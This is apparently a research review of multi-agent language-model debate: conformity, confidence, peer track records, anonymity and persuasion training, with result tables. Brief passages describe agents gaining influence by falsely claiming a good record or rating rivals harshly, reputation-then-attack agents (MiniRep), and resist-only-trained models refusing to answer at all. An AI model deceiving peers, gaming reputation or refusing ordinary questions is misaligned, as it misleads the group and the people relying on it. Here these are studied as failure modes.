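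| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with diverse starts | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Diverse starts, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Confidence training and diverse starts | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Starting with diverse answers made up for the harm debate had done and brought debate slightly above a vote. Once the agents had learned to use confidence, diverse starting answers added half a point for Qwen and nothing for Llama.

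The method also discards how often each answer was sampled. If six of ten sampled answers agree and the other four are all different, the selection keeps one of each, and the agents can no longer tell which answer was the most common. The method helps only if they can recognise the right answer from something else, such as its reasoning or confidence. It also samples twice as many first answers as the five-agent vote, so a vote among all ten would have been a fairer comparison.

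### How sure should two agents be together?

A group also needs to know how much to trust its final answer. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) studied this in two-agent debates, using 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

Their main method starts by limiting when an agent may change its answer. After one exchange, the agent keeps its new answer only if the exchange raised its confidence by more than a set threshold. Otherwise it goes back to its first answer. The threshold, which is fitted on questions with known answers, directly controls how easily the agent is persuaded. However, a convincing false argument can also raise confidence enough to pass the test.

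The method then combines the two agents' confidence. If they agree, it multiplies their odds of being right. If they disagree, it picks the more confident agent's answer and divides that agent's odds by the other's. An agent that is 80% sure has odds of 4, and one that is 70% sure has odds of 2.33:

| | If independent | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 90% | 81% |
| They disagree | 63% | 59% |

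The discount corrects for treating the two agents as independent when they share mistakes and have read each other's reasoning. It multiplies the logarithm of the combined odds by a number fitted on questions with known answers. This number was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, and the table uses its median, 0.65. At that value, agreement from a peer that is 70% sure barely raises the confidence of an agent that is 80% sure. The discount nearly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy but never changed the group's answer.

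The combined confidence was better than that of a single agent or an ordinary debate at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it is useful for deciding which answers a person should check. The answers themselves improved less consistently. The table shows changes in weighted F1, an accuracy measure that balances the answer categories, compared with the better agent of the pair working alone. All confidences are the agents' own ratings:

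| Method | Yes/no reading questions | Stance (VAST) | Stance (EZStance) | Hate speech | College exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Debate only after disagreement | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.6 | +4.8 | +3.1 |
| Lin and Hooi's method | −5.3 | −6.2 | −7.3 | −2.8 | +4.4 |
| Confidence threshold and combination | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +3.4 | +3.4 |

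In this test, showing agents each other's confidence did no better overall than ordinary debate. This weakens the case for Lin and Hooi's method, though the models were smaller and most of the tasks more ambiguous than in the original study. Restricting when agents could change their answers and skipping debate when they already agreed each avoided most of the losses.

The evidence is even weaker for agents that carry out long tasks. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of the current step.

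### Learning whom to read instead

Wu and colleagues, who built the DEAR debate system, object to using confidence at all. They argue that models often express high confidence in faulty reasoning even after calibration, so passing on only confident responses can give errors more influence and make conformity worse.

Their own data only partly support this. One of the systems they tested, CortexDebate, uses confidence to decide which agents read each other. The table compares ordinary debate with CortexDebate, using three Qwen3-8B agents:

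| Questions | Right agent joins a wrong majority | Wrong agent joins a right majority | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 43.3% → 19.2% | 65.2% → 69.7% | 93.5% → 94.0% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 51.4% → 23.3% | 73.9% → 59.6% | 76.3% → 69.3% |
| School science (ARC-C) | 22.5% → 16.7% | 74.5% → 83.3% | 90.0% → 91.8% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 41.7% → 20.8% | 79.3% → 68.3% | 68.8% → 70.8% |

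The confidence-based system reduced harmful conformity on all four sets, perhaps because its agents read responses from fewer peers. But it also blocked useful corrections on two of the sets and lowered accuracy on harder maths by seven points. The objection applies better to another system, which filters responses by how predictable their wording is to the model. On harder maths and school science, that system made agents with the right answer more likely to join a wrong majority than ordinary debate did.

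DEAR uses the similarity between agents' responses instead of their confidence. After each round, a separate program measures how similar each pair's conclusions and reasoning are. A small trained controller then decides which peers' responses each agent will read in the next round. It can hide a majority from a lone dissenter or show a wavering agent both sides. Another controller sets the randomness of the agents' output. Both controllers learn from a reward that depends on whether the group's final answer is right, while the language models stay unchanged.

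The table gives average accuracy on four maths sets and four question-answering sets:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, maths | Qwen3-8B, questions | GPT-4o-mini, maths | GPT-4o-mini, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 3 answers | 65.2% | 68.2% | 55.5% | 68.9% |
| Vote among 16 answers | 66.6% | 66.9% | 59.7% | 70.3% |
| CortexDebate | 63.5% | 67.2% | 56.5% | 69.7% |
| DEAR | 72.3% | 73.7% | 65.1% | 75.0% |

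DEAR beat even the 16-answer vote by about five to seven points on average, without using more text. It had little or no advantage over that vote on the easiest sets, grade-school maths and school science. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DEAR averaged 62.6% on three hard maths sets, compared with 49.3% for ordinary debate, but this test used at most 100 questions per set.

These gains are larger than those from any of the confidence methods, but the learned choice of peers may not explain all of them, since DEAR's agents also follow a protocol for checking objections. The controllers' training seems to transfer partly to other kinds of task. With GPT-4o-mini, controllers trained only on maths scored 76.0% on TruthfulQA, compared with 72.0% for ordinary debate and 83.5% for controllers trained on question answering.

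Similarity alone isn't enough to identify which of two conflicting answers is right. But the controller also receives a label identifying each agent, and each agent has its own persona, such as a fact-checker or a careful reader. So it could learn that one persona is usually more reliable than another, whatever confidence either would state.

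## Should an agent judge peers by their track record?

An agent should judge peers by their track record if the record covers similar questions and somebody has checked the answers. An agent that can't check an argument may still know how often its author has been right. The danger is that the agent will accept a trusted peer's answer when that peer makes a new mistake.

Suppose an agent has no idea which of two options is correct. A peer that is right 90% of the time says A, and two peers that are right 60% of the time say B. If all three judged independently, the odds on A are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4, a probability of 80%, so the agent should side with the stronger peer. At least six of the weaker peers would have to say B before the agent should choose B.

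Sounding sure can raise a peer's self-reported confidence but not its track record. Without track records, agents may defer to whichever peer won't change its answer. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) reports that an agent's influence on its group is strongly related to its stubbornness and to its confidence relative to the others, and that there is some tendency for competent agents to have more influence.

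### Models that ignored the record

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to use peers' track records. They showed a model five past questions with two peers' answers to each, but didn't say which answers were right. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The model then saw a new question with both peers' answers, sometimes with their reasoning, and gave its own answer. The researchers trained it with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right.

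At test time they changed the peers' behaviour on the new question. In one version the peers swapped roles, so that the reliable one was wrong and the unreliable one right. In another, both were wrong. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-3B on competition maths (Math500) and coding problems (LiveCode):

| Questions, and what the peers showed | Roles as before | Roles swapped | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
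| Math500, answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Math500, answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| LiveCode, answers only | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| LiveCode, answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |

The model's accuracy changed little when the reliable and unreliable peers swapped roles. If it had relied on their track records, it would have adopted the formerly reliable peer's mistakes and its accuracy would have fallen sharply, so it was mostly evaluating the answers themselves. Llama 3.2-3B behaved the same way.

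Qwen's accuracy collapsed when both peers were wrong. It scored 64.9% on Math500 when trained without peers, so with two wrong answers in view it failed to solve nearly all the problems it could have solved alone. The training probably encouraged this, because one of the two peers had always been right. The model could always find the correct answer by choosing between them, and never had to reject both.

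The test sets were small. The Math500 percentages are consistent with a set of 37 questions, on which the 10.8-point drop after the swap would be a difference of four questions. But the fall to 5.4% is far too large to be chance.

### Reading the history first

The remedy splits the task into two stages. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of how reliable each peer has been. It then answers the new question after seeing the profile, in place of the history, and its peers' current answers. Because the first stage hides the new question, the model can't skip the history and judge the peers by their latest answers. Even without training, this raised Qwen's accuracy on LiveCode from 50.0% to 75.7% with answers only.

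Zhou and colleagues then trained both stages in two ways. One version used only the outcome reward. The other also required the model to end its profile by naming the most trustworthy peer, and gave the first stage a reward of 1 for the right name and 0 for a wrong one.

| Qwen 2.5-3B | One stage | Two stages, outcome reward | Two stages, reward for naming the peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500, answers only | 73.0% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
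| Math500, with reasoning | 86.5% | 94.6% | 100% |
| LiveCode, answers only | 75.7% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| LiveCode, with reasoning | 86.5% | 91.9% | 100% |

The naming reward works only when the stages are separate. Adding it to the one-stage version lowered accuracy on Math500 with answers only from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the name from the current answers. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, since one peer was always right and copying it would score 100%.

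A harder test used four peers and newer models. In the "deceptive" version, one model wrote all four peers' responses, arguing persuasively for the right answer as one peer and for wrong answers as the other three. In the "weak" version, the peers were one strong model, Gemini 3 Flash, and three much smaller ones. The table gives accuracy on 90 MMLU-Pro questions when the tested models could see the peers' reasoning. Only Qwen 3-4B was trained for the task.

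| Model | Alone | Deceptive peers, without → with the record | Weak peers, without → with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 78.9% → 90.0% | 78.9% → 84.4% |
| Qwen 3-30B | 75.6% | 81.1% → 92.2% | 82.2% → 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% → 91.1% | 83.3% → 83.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% → 90.0% | 86.7% → 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% → 87.8% | 85.6% → 86.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% → 98.9% | 85.6% → 86.7% |

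The track record helped most when the arguments were equally fluent and only it distinguished good peers from bad. With honest but weak peers, the larger models gained one point or none, perhaps because they could already recognise a poor answer. Gemini 3 Flash gained little from a strong peer that was another copy of itself, and on 40 graduate-level science questions its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 85.0%.

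### When the trusted peer is wrong

The swapped roles hurt a model once it uses the record. The next table shows how larger models did on the same 40 science questions, with deceptive peers and answers only, after each model named the peer it trusted most. In the last column, the model also received an answer it had worked out on its own.

| Model | Alone | Reliable peer right | Reliable peer wrong, another right | All peers wrong | All peers wrong, own answer included |
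|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 55.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored 7.5 points higher than it did working alone when the reliable peer was right, and 55 points lower when that peer was wrong. On these figures, using the peer's track record stops helping once the peer is wrong on more than about 12% of questions. The limit is about 25% for the other two models, because they deferred less.

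Working out an answer independently seems to be a safeguard with little downside. It recovered 7.5 to 20 points of accuracy when every peer was wrong, and didn't lower any of the three models' accuracy when the reliable peer was right. All three still scored below what they could do alone, so an agent should give more weight to answers from a peer with a good record but still do its own work.

### Records from similar debates

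Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, keep a record that depends on the situation. Their system first runs debates on training questions and stores every round after the first answers, including what each agent said and whether it was right. In a new debate, each agent retrieves a few similar cases from its memory and reads them. It also uses them to score each peer:

reliability = sum of the similarities for cases the peer got right / sum of all the similarities,

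where similarity compares the peer's current response with its response in the stored case. Suppose the similarities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the peer was right in the first and third cases. Its reliability is 1.4 / 2.0, or 0.70. The system marks a response as "high confidence" if the score is above 0.55 and "low confidence" if it is below 0.45, and leaves it unmarked in between.

The system chooses cases based on how much the agents agree. When they are divided, it favours similar cases in which the agent ended up right. When most of them agree, it looks for more varied cases, including some where a majority was wrong. Choosing cases this way may help the agent think, but it makes the record less representative, since a peer is probably right more often in debates that went well.

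Jin and colleagues ran three agents for three rounds, and tested the marks and the retrieved cases separately. The table averages accuracy over maths, economics, engineering and common misconceptions:

| Model | Vote among nine answers | Ordinary debate | Marks only | Cases only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3% | 57.1% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 78.0% |
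| Gemma-3-4B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 49.0% | 50.5% |

(For Gemma with cases only, the paper prints 47.9%, but its four scores average 49.0%.)

The full system beat ordinary debate by one to four points, and by about 1.4 on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini. The marks, the part that judges peers by their record, added at most one point on their own. This effect may be small partly because the peers were copies of one model, so their records were unlikely to differ much.

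The gains were larger on questions where the first majority was wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B, final accuracy on these questions rose from 17.6% to 29.4% in economics and from 17.4% to 27.1% in engineering. Adding the marks reduced harmful changes in nine of twelve combinations of model and subject, and increased corrections in nine. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful changes on the engineering questions fell from 41.0% to 25.5%. But anything that weakens a majority will seem effective on questions chosen because the majority was wrong, so overall accuracy is the fairer test.

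### A record counts for more than a title

Models do respond to a record when somebody states it outright. Batra and colleagues showed three models a peer's argument for an answer the model had not given. They described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how each change in the description multiplied the odds of the model choosing the peer's answer over its own:

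| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor record to strong record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| No description to professor with a poor record | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In all three models, the record mattered more than the title, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This priority is right because a title is only indirect evidence of accuracy. It may also explain why two stages helped in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Models tend to overlook a peer's history, but they act on a profile that states it plainly.

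The statement doesn't have to be true to influence the models. The descriptions were invented, and the models had no past answers to check them against. An agent that could write its own description could therefore gain influence by claiming a good record.

Labels unrelated to a peer's reliability also influence models. When Batra and colleagues labeled a peer's response "your own", the odds of Llama choosing that peer's answer tripled. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had an effect about 45 times smaller.

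### Hiding who said what

If labels distort judgment, a system can remove them. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares two debate prompts. The standard prompt shows an agent its own last response, labelled as such, followed by the other agents' responses. The anonymous prompt lists all the responses in random order, without labelling the agent's own.

The researchers looked at pairs of agents that disagreed, and counted how often an agent switched to its peer's answer and how often it kept its own. Two copies of one model are equally likely to be right, so on average neither choice should be more common. On medical questions, the rates were:

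| Model | Switched / kept, with labels | Switched / kept, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% / 27% | 50% / 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% / 19% | 51% / 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% / 39% | 39% / 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% / 49% | 41% / 48% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% / 38% | 51% / 47% |

Labels shifted agents towards their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The near-even split without labels is weak evidence of better reasoning, because an agent picking at random would also keep its own response about half the time.

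The rates of good and bad changes are more informative. With Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, anonymity reduced harmful changes by 64% and beneficial ones by only 15%. Yet accuracy on the benchmarks stayed about the same, perhaps because changing one agent's answer often doesn't change the result of the vote.

Batra's and Choi's teams both tested Llama-3.1-8B, but their results point in opposite directions. Batra and colleagues found that the label "your own" made a response more persuasive, while Choi and colleagues found that labels made agents favour their peers. The measurements differ, since Batra's team read the model's preference before it wrote any reasoning and Choi's team counted its written answers. The standard prompt also asks the agent to update its response after considering the *other* agents' opinions, which may push it towards those opinions regardless of the labels.

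A majority can still sway an agent when its peers are anonymous. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a model gave in to unnamed peers on 35.75% of humanities questions, and on 81.00% when the researchers added a line saying that the peers agreed. Naming the peers did not make that line more effective.

Anonymity works well when the agents are copies of the same model, or when peers have impressive roles but no evidence behind them, because the labels then carry little useful information. Track records are more useful when the group's members really differ in accuracy on the kind of question at hand. Choi and colleagues tried to test whether anonymity wastes expertise by giving one Qwen2.5-7B agent the role of a doctor. With anonymity, the other agents adopted the doctor's answers a third less often, the same reduction as for a general assistant. But the two roles were about equally accurate on their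 own, at roughly 80%, so the doctor had no extra expertise for anonymity to hide.

The two approaches are compatible. A system could shuffle the responses and replace each name with a reliability score, so the agent would see the score for each answer without knowing which peer gave it. None of these experiments tried that.

### Reliability that varies by topic or over time

A single score can mislead if a peer is good at one subject and poor at another. Suppose a peer is right on 95% of maths questions and 50% of two-option history questions, for an overall record of 72.5%. An agent that is 65% sure of a history answer would switch to the peer's answer if it relied on the overall record, even though the peer does no better than chance on history. Retrieving similar cases, as Jin and colleagues do, is one way to avoid this.

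Dividing a record by topic also leaves fewer answers in each part. Five answers easily separate a peer that is always right from one that is always wrong, as in Zhou and colleagues' diagnostic tests, but they are much less useful for comparing a peer that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time. The better peer would score higher in only half of such comparisons, tie in 27%, and score lower in 23%.

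Reliability can also change when an operator replaces the model behind an agent or somebody takes the agent over. Giving recent answers more weight makes the track record reflect such changes sooner, but also makes it noisier, and it still can't catch the first failure. Zhou and colleagues warn about trusted peers that later fail or become compromised. The memory Jin and colleagues describe doesn't update during use.

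*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that behave well to earn a reputation and then attack. In its example, three malicious agents with high reputations give the centre of a circle as (3, 1), while seven honest ones correctly give (3, −1). If each malicious agent has three times the weight of an honest one, the wrong answer wins the weighted vote nine to seven. The paper's system therefore also assesses the current answers, and a poor assessment can cancel a good reputation. On competition maths, it beat systems that relied on reputation alone, with and without attackers.

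### When nobody has marked the past answers

Jin and colleagues' method requires a record of how each past debate turned out, taken from an answer key, a verifier or the result of running code, but many groups have only a transcript of who said what.

An agent can then try to mark the old answers itself, as the models in Zhou and colleagues' experiments had to do. This can be easier than judging the current answers, since the agent can learn whom to trust from the past questions it is able to answer. But the method is least reliable in subjects the agent is weak in, where it most needs help. On MMLU-Pro, most models identified the reliable peer more than 90% of the time. On the science questions, the larger models did so 85% to 92.5% of the time, while Qwen 3-4B and 8B did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An agent with a misconception will also mark down the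 peers that don't share it.

Another substitute is to have agents rate one another. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), such ratings tracked the models' accuracy on two benchmarks with known answers, though this doesn't show that the ratings are accurate elsewhere. An agent can also improve its rank by rating its competitors harshly, even if it can't rate itself.

How often a group has followed an agent is a poor guide to how often that agent was right. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) includes a history in which one agent's proposals, such as painting a wall blue, repeatedly win the vote. This history contains no evidence about the agent's accuracy, even though it looks like a record of success.

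Scoring agents by how often they match the majority has a similar flaw. Suppose three copies of one model always agree and are right 80% of the time on questions with two options, while an independent fourth agent is right 95% of the time. The copies always match the majority, so they get perfect scores. The fourth agent matches the majority only 77% of the time, and it loses credit mostly on questions where it could have corrected the copies. Counting the copies as one source, as Zhang and colleagues do, removes their advantage but leaves a one-to-one tie whenever the fourth agent disagrees with them. Their system also has a small language model assess whether each answer is correct, which could break the tie if that model is accurate enough.

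## Can training teach a model to keep right answers and give up wrong ones?

Models can learn this to a useful extent through training. Training on a mix of good and bad advice has made them better at both resisting bad advice and accepting good advice, while general instructions to be more or less agreeable have not improved both together. But training a model only to hold firm makes it much harder to correct, and even well-trained models can lose accuracy by listening to peers that give poor answers.

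### Training on both kinds of persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced Persuasion-Balanced Training. Its examples come from arguments about trivia questions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Each model answers the question separately.
2. The models take turns to reply. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies from different prompts. Some prompts tell it to persuade the other model through logic, emotion or claims of expertise, and others tell it to accept or resist the other model's answer.
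3. Each reply opens a new branch, so the conversation grows into a tree. A branch ends when the two models agree, or after four turns.
4. A program scores every reply by the right answers it contains and leads to.
5. When two alternative replies to the same message give different answers, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred example and the other the rejected one.

The score is

score of a reply = (1 if its answer is right, 0 if not) + the scores of the replies that directly follow it.

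In the paper's example, one model suggests Paul McCartney when the right answer is Shirley Bassey. A reply that insists on Bassey scores 3, with one point for its own right answer and two for the right answers that follow. As written, the formula can also reward a model for refusing a right answer. Accepting the answer ends the branch with one point, while refusing it continues the argument and can earn several points from the other model's right answers.

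The researchers had more examples of resistance than of acceptance, so they discarded the surplus. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimisation to make those replies more likely relative to the rejected ones. For comparison, they also trained one version only on examples of acceptance and another only on examples of resistance.

The test used new trivia dialogues. In half of them, the model's side had given the right answer and the other side argued for a wrong one, and in the other half it was the reverse. Each cell gives the share of right answers kept, the share of wrong answers corrected, and the overall accuracy, in percent:

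| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 / 65.6 / 45.4 | 27.1 / 59.2 / 43.2 | 54.5 / 61.5 / 58.0 |
| Accept-only | 20.9 / 62.6 / 41.7 | 27.6 / 57.4 / 42.5 | 41.7 / 66.2 / 54.0 |
| Resist-only | 64.7 / 22.4 / 43.6 | 54.7 / 19.4 / 37.1 | 50.7 / 13.7 / 32.2 |
| Balanced | 53.0 / 59.2 / 56.1 | 61.7 / 60.2 / 61.0 | 80.4 / 68.7 / 74.6 |

Balanced training raised both resistance and receptiveness in the two Llama models. In Mistral, it raised resistance by 28 points but lowered receptiveness by six. Resist-only training eliminated most of each model's receptiveness, and it didn't raise resistance in the 70B model. Some resist-only training runs produced models that refused to answer questions at all.

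In a simpler test with no peer answer to adopt, the researchers replied to each of the model's answers with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", which contains no evidence. The 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% without balanced training, but stayed at about 73% with it. For the 8B model, balanced training lowered accuracy before the challenge from 61.6% to 54.7% and raised accuracy after it from 34.4% to 52.4%.

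### The verdict depends on starting accuracy

In the dialogue test, exactly half of the starting answers were right, which isn't true of most agents. On Mistral-7B, resist-only training looks slightly worse than no training, at 43.6% against 45.4%. The formula for accuracy after discussion gives the result for other mixes:

| Mistral-7B | 50% right at first | 70% right at first | 90% right at first |
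|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.4% | 37.4% | 29.3% |
| Resist-only | 43.6% | 52.0% | 60.5% |
| Balanced | 56.1% | 54.9% | 53.6% |
| Never changing an answer | 50.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

Only the results for the three versions of the model at 50% come from the experiment. The rest were calculated for this report, assuming that resistance and receptiveness stay the same as the mix changes. They might not, since a model that is right more often probably also has better knowledge to support its answers.

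When 70% of the starting answers are right, resist-only training beats no training by almost 15 points and comes within three points of balanced training. Above about 76%, it beats balanced training too. So a test with equal numbers of right and wrong starting answers can't show which training is best for a strong agent.

The last row is more sobering. At 70%, a Mistral model that ignored everyone would beat all three versions. The test is a harsh one, because somebody argues for a wrong answer every time the model starts with a right one, whereas peers in a real debate often agree. Still, it's possible to work out the starting accuracy at which each model would break even:

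| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 45% | 57% |
| Resist-only | 39% | 30% | 22% |
| Balanced | 56% | 61% | 78% |

A model gains from these dialogues below its break-even point and loses above it. Balanced training raised this threshold for all three models, by 21 points for the largest, so they benefit from listening over a wider range. Resist-only training lowered the threshold, so a resist-only model can almost never gain from the dialogues, though it can lose less than an untrained one.

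### The order of speaking

How easily a model could be persuaded also affected which member of a team led the other. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-70B with the weaker 8B model on 1,000 trivia questions. Both models answered independently, and then the first speaker read the other's answer and replied, so it was also the first to be exposed to influence.

With two untrained models, the team's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the strong model went first than when the weak model did, because of the weak model's influence. Balanced training of the strong model reduced this gap to about two points and raised average accuracy over the two orders from 71.7% to about 74%.

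The effect carried over to the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA:

| Team | Weak model first | Strong model first |
|---|---|---|
| Both untrained | 78.5% | 73.2% |
| Strong model trained | 77.7% | 78.5% |

Here, training removed the penalty for choosing the wrong order but did not raise the best result. This still helps when nobody knows in advance which model is stronger on a given question.

The trained 8B model had learned to compare its own answer with the other one and choose the more plausible. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict when the 8B model would switch, and its predictions were right 96% of the time. They were almost as accurate when based only on the probabilities the 8B model gave to the two answers. How confident the speakers sounded made no significant difference.

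That rule is sensible, and it explains how a model can recognise a right answer it failed to produce. But knowing whether the other answer was right did not significantly improve the prediction, so a model that finds a misconception more plausible than the truth will follow the misconception. This fits Hu's argument that a model can filter its revisions only as well as it can tell its own right answers from its wrong ones.

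### A quiz with simulated peers

KAIROS, the benchmark for which Song and colleagues defined resistance and receptiveness, puts a model among three to six simulated peers in a quiz:

1. The model answers a question alone.
2. It then sees four earlier quiz rounds, with its own answers and its peers'. Each peer has a "trust level", which is how often it agreed with the model in those rounds, whether or not they were right.
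3. The peers answer the new question. A peer may support the model's answer, oppose it with a plausible wrong one, or oppose it with an "easy" alternative. The easy alternative is the right answer if the model was wrong, and an implausible one if the model was right.
4. The model answers again.

The design favours holding firm. Because the three kinds of behaviour are equally common, an opposing peer is right in half of the cases where the model is wrong. An opposing peer is always wrong when the model is right, and the untrained models started at 57% accuracy, so opposing peers were right only about 21% of the time.

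A history of agreement made peers more persuasive, whether they were right or wrong. When peers pushed a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if those peers had always disagreed with it before, and 54.0% if they had always agreed. Past agreement also raised the rate at which it accepted corrections, but by less, from 67.1% to 72.5%.

Song and colleagues tried three ways to improve five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

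- **Prompting.** An "empowered" prompt told the model to be confident and judge its peers critically. A "reflective" one asked it to review its answer.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model saw the quiz history and the peers' answers, and learned to imitate a template containing the right answer.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. This method is called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation).

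The researchers tested several versions of the reinforcement learning, some with peers in the training questions and some without. The best version included peers, let the model reason freely and used an outcome reward. A more elaborate reward, given to the model for debating with itself in several "voices", did no better.

Averaged over the five models and four kinds of question, the results were:

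| Training | Alone | With peers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1% | 45.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning | 65.6% | 60.8% |

Fine-tuning made the models change their answers more readily, lowering resistance by about 16 points and raising receptiveness by less than seven. Reinforcement learning raised receptiveness and left resistance within a point of the untrained level. Some of the accuracy gain probably comes from reasoning, since the reinforcement learning prompt included an instruction to reason first, while the standard test prompt called for only an answer.

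### More accurate but less robust?

Song and colleagues also measure robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy when peers appear, as a proportion of its accuracy when answering alone. They say in their abstract that the best training lowered robustness, but their results only partly support this. On average, peers reduced accuracy by just under five points both before and after the training, which was a slightly smaller proportion afterwards.

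Robustness did fall clearly in the smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-3B. Before training, its accuracy was 48.9% alone and 49.6% with peers. Training raised both figures, to 61.3% alone and 58.3% with peers, but the model was now three points less accurate with peers than alone.

A model can become less robust in this sense just by getting better at the task, without becoming any easier to mislead. Suppose its resistance is 0.85 and its receptiveness is 0.20. If it starts at 57% accuracy, its gains and losses cancel. If training raises its starting accuracy to 66% and leaves both rates unchanged, peers now lower its accuracy to 63%, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

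Training without peers did cause a real problem. The contrast is sharpest for Qwen2.5-7B on the three sets of reasoning questions:

| Method | Alone | With peers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.4% | 45.7% |
| Empowered prompt | 68.1% | 48.4% |
| Reflective prompt | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.5% | 39.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without peers | 81.2% | 65.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with peers | 73.8% | 72.9% |

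The model trained alone was more accurate when solving problems alone, but its accuracy fell 15 points when it worked with peers, compared with less than one point for the model trained with peers. Testing the models only on solo accuracy would therefore have led to choosing the wrong one for group deliberation.

The choice of training questions mattered too. In one version, the researchers trained the model only on questions it had first answered wrongly. On those questions, the model can never lose any reward by changing its first answer, much as in accept-only training. Qwen2.5-14B then scored 77.1% alone and 63.6% with peers on the reasoning sets, compared with 82.7% and 76.9% when it trained on all the questions.

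Training improved the model's performance when it deliberated with peers, but even the best version would have scored higher, on average, by ignoring them.

### Training on its own disagreements

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, came closer to that goal. Their method trains one model both to solve maths problems alone and to revise its solution after seeing another:

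1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. The training uses only problems on which some solutions are right and others wrong.
2. A program picks two of the eight. In the version that worked best overall, they are a solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, in random order.
3. The model sees one as its own earlier solution and the other as another agent's. The prompt asks it to find where they conflict, criticise the faulty steps, and either switch or defend its answer.
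4. The model earns +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, both for the original solutions and for the revisions.

Both solutions in a pair can be wrong, so the model sometimes has to reject both. This may help prevent the collapse that Zhou and colleagues saw after training in which one of two peers was always right.

The paper also explains how such training could escape the result from *Debate or Vote*, in which agents that merely count answers gain nothing on average. It adds a "private critique" to the counts. After reading its peers, an agent adds some weight of its own to the answers it judges sound. Let S be the total of its old counts, p its probability of answering correctly, n the number of answers it reads, m the weight of its critique, and q the average share of that weight on the right answer. Then its expected new probability is

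(S × p + n × p + m × q) / (S + n + m).

Expected accuracy rises whenever the agent's critique is better than its current beliefs (q > p). The earlier agents with counts (3, 2) answer correctly 60% of the time and read five answers. If each adds a critique with a weight of 1 that supports the right answer 80% of the time, their expected accuracy rises to 6.8 / 11, or 61.8%. A second round with an equally good critique adds only about one more point, because the counts have grown and each new judgment matters less.

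The proof doesn't show that training produces a good critique. The experiments have to do that, and they compare self-debate with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same maths problems. The table averages four sets of competition and textbook maths, with five agents and one round of debate:

| Model | Ordinary training, vote → debate | Self-debate training, vote → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
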